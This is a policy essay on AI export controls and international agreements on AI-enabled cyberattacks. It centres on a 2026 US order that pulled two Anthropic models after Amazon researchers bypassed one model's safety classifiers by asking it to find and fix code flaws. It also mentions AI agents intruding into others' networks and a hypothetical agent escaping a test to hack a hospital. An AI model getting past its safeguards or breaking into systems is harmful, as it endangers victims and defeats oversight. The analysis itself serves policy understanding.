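In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that it applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

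Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Nobody could export these weights to the lowest tier, which included China and Russia. In the rest of the world, only companies headquartered in the top tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

The threshold was easy to apply because developers know how much computing power they use, but it was a poor measure of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Toronto worm used a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, far below any such threshold.

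Because BIS exempted published weights, a company that kept a powerful model on its own servers and monitored its customers had to observe limits on where it stored copies, while a company that posted an equally powerful model on the internet faced no such limits.

The Trump administration never applied the control. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the whole rule, which also capped chip exports, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes it as unenforced. That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed export controls on open-weight models and said America should export the best ones, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Ten months later the administration imposed a much broader control on one company's models.

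### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could let the government examine their strongest models before release. The scheme was voluntary, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public. When a customer asked it about cyberattacks or certain biological topics, classifiers blocked the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted defenders in Project Glasswing could use it.

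Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

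The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required an individual licence before any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere (News Times 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). He also warned of civil and criminal penalties.

The order didn't forbid Americans from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, and many of its staff were foreigners. By about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Even a company with only American customers might have struggled to comply, because other software can call a model in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business could make a deemed export if a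 foreign contractor used an office program that automatically sent requests to a controlled model.

Reports also give reasons other than Amazon's discovery. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post account that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company once the government asked. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access.

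TechSpot, citing The Economist, reports that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. This account is third-hand, and it is unclear how much the exercise influenced the order. It would explain why the agency was alarmed, but it is much less relevant to Fable 5, because the Amazon bypass concerned what a member of the public could get past the safeguards.

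### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in a defined set of countries.

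The second provision is a poor fit for the order because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick applied it to people everywhere, including Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear some factual basis but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

Both provisions also apply only if access counts as an export. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the source code. The government could answer that access gradually transfers the technology, because a rival can "distil" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is unlikely to succeed, because the same regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed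 exports even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating individual answers, which customers do receive, as controlled technology. Just Security argues that leading models can probably already produce information that US law controls. For cyberattack, this approach would bring in the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software, which have exceptions for people who report flaws or respond to attacks. It would also be hard to enforce across millions of conversations a day, and Lutnick's letter was about the models rather than their answers.

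Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### What the two sides dispute

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other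 model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar control, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said that criminals don't care about export rules and that he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. His example supports his point that the order withheld little, but it also raises concern about the models that stayed on sale.

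Anthropic has the better evidence about the bypass itself. Its comparison with other models is specific, and an outside expert who read the report agreed with the company. But the comparison applies only to the tasks in that report. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, so a bypass that exposed all of its abilities would have been serious.

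The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said it had declined to fix the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware. Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes an unnamed official blaming the company's "recklessness". Another official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get the model withdrawn. People close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times without hearing any objection, and that the 90-minute deadline came without details of the threat. These accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic may have told officials it thought the finding was trivial, and they may have taken that as a refusal.

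Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of a grudge. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Nobody outside the government can properly test that explanation, because the department didn't publish its reasoning.

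### Release in two steps

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). His letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of these institutions more than it trusted classifiers on a model open to the public.

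The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It promised the government earlier access to strong models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while the company discussed wider access with officials.

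The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The technique it targets was asking the model to find and fix flaws, so Anthropic satisfied the government partly by making Fable 5 less useful to people who repair software.

### What the order achieved

The best argument for such a control is that it gives defenders time. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos should go through the government first, so that the government could harden its own systems. FDD (2025), published by a Washington research institute, is mainly about chips but argues similarly that well-chosen controls delay China and give the United States time to move ahead.

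The June 2026 order did little to give defenders a head start. It took Mythos 5 away from them as well, leaving them with only older models for the first two weeks. Approved American institutions then regained access to it only a few days before Fable 5 returned to the public, which left little time to harden systems. A licence that exempted vetted defenders from the start would have served this purpose far better, and it would have looked much like the trusted access that Anthropic was already running.

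Denying the models to hostile intelligence services is a separate aim. Anthropic already tried to keep adversaries out, and a licence requirement would not by itself expose a spy who posed as an American customer. The order stopped such spies only because Anthropic shut the service down for everyone. The order also did not address American criminals, who need no export licence and could have used the same bypass.

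Much of the harm fell on foreign defenders. The order formally treated a hospital's security team in Toronto the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Some security professionals accepted government regulation but objected to how the government had imposed the controls. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* says that states have a right to regulate companies, and calls for a more transparent process. Anthropic similarly wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear rules.

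*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article from Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the quick reversal showed how hard it is to sustain a control while comparable models remain available elsewhere. The argument applies to the routine work in Amazon's report. It applies less to Mythos 5, which was ahead of its competitors that June, so there was a stronger case for controlling Mythos 5 than Fable 5. Even that kind of lead is temporary, because open-weight models catch up quickly. Lawfare has published a broader argument that denying rivals access doesn't keep the United States ahead.

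### Models whose weights anyone can download

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work for these models only at the right chokepoints. Most of these must come before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

One candidate for export controls is the supply of computing power for training. A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain American-owned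 customers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

This rule controls the physical chip and makes the licence depend on whom the data centre serves. It avoids the main legal weakness of the June order because it doesn't treat remote use as an export. It could slow the training of future Chinese models, including open-weight ones, but would not affect those already published.

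Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, may be another chokepoint. If foreign laboratories use closed models this way to improve their open-weight models, as Anthropic says some have done, then limits on large-scale access could delay those open-weight models. A developer can enforce such limits by monitoring for unusual volumes of queries, without blocking all foreign users.

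The United States could also require American companies to obtain a licence before publishing weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections. American courts have protected published computer code before. A domestic licence requirement wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models are among the most important to control.

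American officials have therefore looked at restricting the use of Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", and it also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. These measures look poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks. Law-abiding American companies would stop using the models, including companies that use them for defence, while a criminal could still download the weights from a server abroad.

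Just Security concludes that export controls may delay a rival and make its progress harder, but can't determine who leads in AI once open-weight models and the skills to adapt them have spread around the world. That delay may be enough if the aim is to gain a few months for patching.

### From one country's control to an agreement

Other governments couldn't have copied the June order because it was a confidential letter to one company about two named products, with no technical description of what made them dangerous. A shared control would need a public list entry that other governments could apply to their own developers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish such an entry in a temporary category, 0Y521, once it has identified the technical features that concern it.

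The entry would need a better threshold than computing power. Tests like those AISI and CAISI run measure the danger more directly, but governments would have to agree on the tests and replace them as they became too easy for newer models. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses, which Anthropic hopes could become the start of a template for global coordination. The scale would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easily others could find it.

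That scale wouldn't transfer easily to a treaty on weights, because anyone who holds the weights can usually remove the safeguards. Its first criterion would also cause trouble if the score depends on what existing tools can do. A country that published a strong model would lower the score of similar models everywhere, and other countries would lose their reason to withhold theirs. States would have to agree on a fixed level of skill or on when to publish.

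Members would also have to give one another's defenders access, which an agreement could do by waiving licences for vetted institutions in every member state. Members could also tell each other when they refuse a customer a licence, so that the customer can't get one from another member state instead. Governments already do some of this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China isn't a member.

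An agreement on closed models that did not include China would leave the main source of strong open-weight models untouched. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government puts equal weight on openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for stronger risk awareness and for AI to be secure and controllable. A Chinese rule that delayed the publication of models above a certain level of cyber capability would be consistent with his call for secure and controllable AI.

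The United States would probably have to accept the same delay for its own open-weight developers. It would also need to separate the agreement from controls that explicitly target China, such as the November rule.

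## What governments have said and agreed

Any agreement on AI cyberattacks would need the United States and China, whose companies make most of the strongest models. Their presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that humans must be involved in launching major military action. In their statements on AI from these summits, neither government mentions a limit on cyberattacks.

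### What each side wanted in September

Cyberattacks were reportedly at the top of the American agenda for the talks in Washington. Stan relays a Nikkei Asia report that American officials wanted to discuss how to curb AI-directed attacks, while China wanted to reopen discussion of the export controls that keep high-end chips from its companies. The report attributes both aims to anonymous sources. Reuters, also citing anonymous sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead a separate dialogue on AI safety in mid-September, but a White House official denied this.

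The two governments did discuss AI that month, during their trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid. The officials met in New York and talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

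If the Nikkei report was right, the American aim had become more modest by then. An alert can help a government contain an attack that has begun, but it doesn't restrain anyone from attacking.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September. That day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. The White House published a fact sheet late that night, and the Chinese State Council published its own version on 26 September.

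*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both summaries of the summit. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The summaries are not a treaty and contain no duty that one country could enforce against the other.

The White House says both sides agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". This makes no practical difference for now, because the White House means the same technology. It could matter later if American officials started to reserve "super intelligence" for the most advanced models. An incident like the Toronto worm, which ran on a small model, might then fall outside the channel as the United States defines it.

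The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and China "in" November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it the "next round", so China apparently counted the September talks as the first round.

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work appears to be separate from the AI channel, which Bessent, a finance minister, had negotiated. Jiang's Track II proposal was for a military hotline dedicated to AI incidents. So far, the two governments have announced an AI channel and work on military communications, but have not said that they will combine them.

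### Which incidents would count

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. As of 17 November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

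Bessent's description fits an accident best. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital. Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion and explain how to stop it, but only if Washington knew about it. OpenAI was slow to document the Medicare intrusion, so the channel would work much better if each government required its developers to report such incidents quickly.

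The channel is less suited to dealing with crime. If a gang used a downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, the developer and the Chinese government might not know that the model was involved. The bank would probably find out first, so the warning would have to go from the United States to China.

The warning channel is least suited to espionage. In the 2025 campaign, which used an American model, the United States would have been warning China about an attack that China's own operators were apparently carrying out. A government might still use the channel to protest, as it can through any embassy.

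### Positions after the summit

American officials soon made clear that they didn't see the dialogue as a step towards international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States had asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

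China was more open to wider rules, at least in principle. On 28 September a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He did not propose a rule for the UN to adopt.

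Bessent gave the fullest description of the planned talks in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". The article doesn't mention cyberattacks.

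Testing is probably the easiest way to bring the subject into the dialogue, since cyber skill is one of the main things CAISI and UK AISI measure before or soon after a model's release. Officials could compare methods without admitting to any operation, but they would have to be careful about which details they share, because a good test of attack skill may contain working exploits.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

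Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Their governments' accounts of what they said about AI only partly overlap.

Bessent gave the stronger version on CNBC the next day. He said that both presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

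The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and doesn't mention military decisions.

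| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Both presidents agreed that humans must be involved in major military operations | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |
| Other safeguards, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

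The two accounts are compatible. Xi and President Biden had already endorsed human control over nuclear weapons decisions in 2024, and Bessent's version would extend that principle to other major military operations. But the Chinese readout doesn't confirm the extension, and nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

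Even on Bessent's account, it is unclear how the agreement would apply to cyberattacks. He described it as covering "any military decisions" but also as covering major actions. Under the broad version, a military AI agent would need a human decision before breaking into even a minor network. Under the narrow version, it would need one only for a major action such as disabling a power grid, and the governments would have to decide which cyber operations are major. Either version might exempt civilian intelligence agencies and their contractors, who do a good deal of hacking.

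Like Sisson's proposal, a requirement for human involvement would do little to prevent attacks that a government wants to carry out, but it would be more useful against automated retaliation that no officer had ordered.

It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and two days before that meeting, the talks were still due. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a session. Officials may have met separately, treated the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or missed the date. There is no public sign that they discussed cyberattacks in a dialogue session that month.

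In his interview, Bessent cited cyberattack as a reason to compete. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. China didn't get the chips it had reportedly wanted. The United States had announced tighter chip controls three days before the meeting, and Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence.

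Trump and Xi also met President Putin that day, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit, the White House reached an accord with AI companies. It may change how American laboratories behave, but it places no obligations on other states because its parties are the US government and private firms.

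Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call of 2018 is a separate document about security in cyberspace generally.

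The promise of alerts is more valuable against cyberattacks, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran most of the agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026, and the victims sometimes waited months to hear about it. The testing promise adds less, because both companies already let outside evaluators such as UK AISI test their models, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when testing is needed.

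The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Call. China's government has more influence over Moonshot and Z.ai than any other government does.

### Calls for a global framework

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call has no legal force because the Secretary-General can't oblige states to negotiate. Governments were about to miss the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and his falls about eleven months later.

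A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. That concern is closer to the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement than to their red line on cyberattack.

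A compact at the G20 could include all four of the leading cyber powers, because the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom are all members. The Paris Call lacks at least two of them. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain would have to persuade an American government that has just asked the group to leave AI alone. The G20 also produces political declarations, not treaties.

Human oversight and disclosure could both apply to cyber agents. A strict oversight rule might require a person to approve an agent's entry into another party's network, and a disclosure rule might have forced OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion sooner. A text could also cover all four headings without imposing either requirement.

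### The UN cyber forum and the autonomous-weapons talks

China's preference for the UN suggests it would want cyberattacks addressed in the Global Mechanism, where Russia has pressed for binding agreements. The two positions are similar, but Guo was speaking about AI governance in general, and Russia's demand isn't specific to AI. The 2025 consensus, which European and developing countries had joined, left the Mechanism with no norm on AI agents.

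Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draw up elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The experts work by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

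Cyber agents do not fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon well, so a rule agreed in Geneva might not cover them. If it did, it would restrict how states use them, and a state could still build such agents and use them under human control.

### What each instrument limits

No instrument or proposal in the table limits the capabilities of AI systems. The table includes the 2015 UN norms for comparison, because they restrict attacks on infrastructure whatever tool the attacker uses.

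| Instrument or proposal | Parties | Legal force | Kind of rule | Bearing on AI cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | Addressed to all states | Voluntary | Use limit | Cover attacks on critical infrastructure that already breach international law |
| Principle on nuclear weapons decisions, November 2024 | US and China | Political statement | Limit on delegating decisions to AI | None directly |
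| AI dialogue, September 2026 | US and China | Political commitment | Contact, possibly exchange of testing methods | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Political commitment | Contact | Could carry warnings of break-ins, but "incident" is undefined |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Political declaration | Testing and contact | Alerts could cover break-ins; no common risk limit |
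| Understanding on military action, 19 November 2026 | US and China, according to Bessent | No published joint text | Limit on delegating decisions to AI | Applies if a cyberattack counts as major military action |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November 2026 | Addressed to all states | None | Not yet settled | Depends on the framework that states negotiate |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November 2026 | Proposed by Britain for the G20 | None yet | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Could require human approval or incident reports, depending on the text |

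## Why leading cyber powers avoid binding limits

Governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn one another of incidents, but no leading cyber power has accepted a binding limit on its own cyberattacks. Officials and analysts defend this with some arguments that apply to almost any limit and others that apply only to limits on what companies build.

### Peacetime intelligence and wartime options

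Governments break into foreign networks mostly to collect intelligence, but they can use the same access for sabotage. An army that wants to shut down an enemy's power grid on the first day of a war has to find a way in beforehand and keep it open, which planners call pre-positioning. A ban on peacetime break-ins would therefore require a state to give up this spying and some of its war plans.

The United States openly values offensive cyber operations. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) promises to deploy "the full suite" of defensive and offensive cyber operations. It credits American cyber operators with supporting the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and leaving adversaries "blind and uncomprehending" during the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though it doesn't explain how. It also calls for rapid adoption of AI agents for "network defense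 and disruption". A 2018 White House statement, archived by The American Presidency Project, already referred to preserving American "overmatch" in cyberspace.

In late February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of power grids, utilities and sensitive networks in China and other rival countries. According to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, the aim was to find software flaws that American forces could exploit in a conflict. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks* adds that nobody had yet decided which companies would take part. The Financial Times report relied on unnamed sources and described plans rather than operations.

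China protested on 2 March, when its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the United States the largest source of instability in cyberspace and said it had pre-positioned itself in China's critical infrastructure even before AI (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). She was answering a question that cited a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who had called the US plan a response to China's own conduct and "lack of guardrails" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*).

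Americans make much the same accusation against China. A New York Times report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, that broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids. Anthropic attributed the AI-run espionage of 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's CSET, examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the armed forces wanted AI in every domain, though the requests don't show how much of the cyber work was for attack. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that, nine days after Mao's protest, a Chinese defence spokesman said all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, but that requirement would still allow a human to order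 an attack.

Russia has used cyberattacks alongside its armies. Microsoft detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks hours before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 (Baldoni, *Fighting AI with AI*, 2026). Several governments had earlier blamed Russia for the NotPetya worm. Britain has had a National Cyber Force for offensive operations since 2020.

More attackers may lead armed forces to want more of these operations. Lori Reynolds, a former head of the US Marine Corps' cyber command, said that AI would strain "persistent engagement", the American practice of constantly confronting adversaries in networks abroad. The practice was designed for a small number of sophisticated opponents. But Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes Reynolds as still wanting to spar with adversaries as far from American territory as possible.

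Earlier limits on useful weapons have a mixed record. *AI and Arms Control* contrasts the ban on blinding lasers, which has worked very well so far, with attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, which failed in wartime. Cyber operations look more like submarines and bombers, which were much more useful than blinding lasers. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear launch decisions are probably the only military matter in which the United States and China would willingly do without AI.

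Governments that consider only what they gain from their own cyber operations overlook that a mutual limit would also remove some of a rival's access to their power grids. Highly connected countries have a lot to lose from attacks on those grids. This argument for limits is stronger for sabotage than for spying, because few governments believe that a rival would stop spying on them.

### Cheating in secret

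Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an agreement on AI partly because it intends to cheat. They also doubt that inspectors could catch it. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing that an inspector could count changes in between. (By their own note, Claude largely wrote the section that contains this second argument, and they edited it.)

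Limits on cyber weapons are hard to verify because the weapons are hard to count. Until 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union checked their arms treaties almost entirely with their own intelligence, as McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Satellite photographs can show missile silos but not exploits.

Dodge and Hochberg have less evidence about China's intentions, which they infer mainly from its record on trade agreements. An official in Beijing could make a similar case against Washington by citing the reported Pentagon plans. Both governments have enough reason for suspicion to want proof of compliance, but neither wants foreign inspectors in its cyber command.

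Martin and Kelly (2026) reply in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can limit the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is plausible for companies training very large models, but it doesn't help much with a military unit that downloads an open-weight model and builds an attack agent around it.

How much cheating matters also depends on what the agreement bans. A government that secretly kept a banned AI agent could gain a real advantage in a war, but it would gain very little from secretly disabling a hospital, and the hospital would know that somebody had attacked it.

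### Open societies and closed ones

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a treaty would bind the two countries unequally, because American law would enforce it at home while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* makes a similar argument about commercial competition, that if the United States limits its own AI firms, other countries can use the time to catch up. It recommends that Americans talk to China without signing any agreement.

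*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) gives some support to the claim about China. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services, and no company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the Communist Party. A promise by Moonshot to keep its best attack model away from the military would therefore mean little if the party wanted the model.

Yet the same regulatory powers would make a limit easy to enforce if Beijing wanted one. Remler describes a central registry of public AI products, a mandatory security assessment before deployment, and rules that give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Chinese regulators could probably add a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to that assessment faster than Congress could pass a law.

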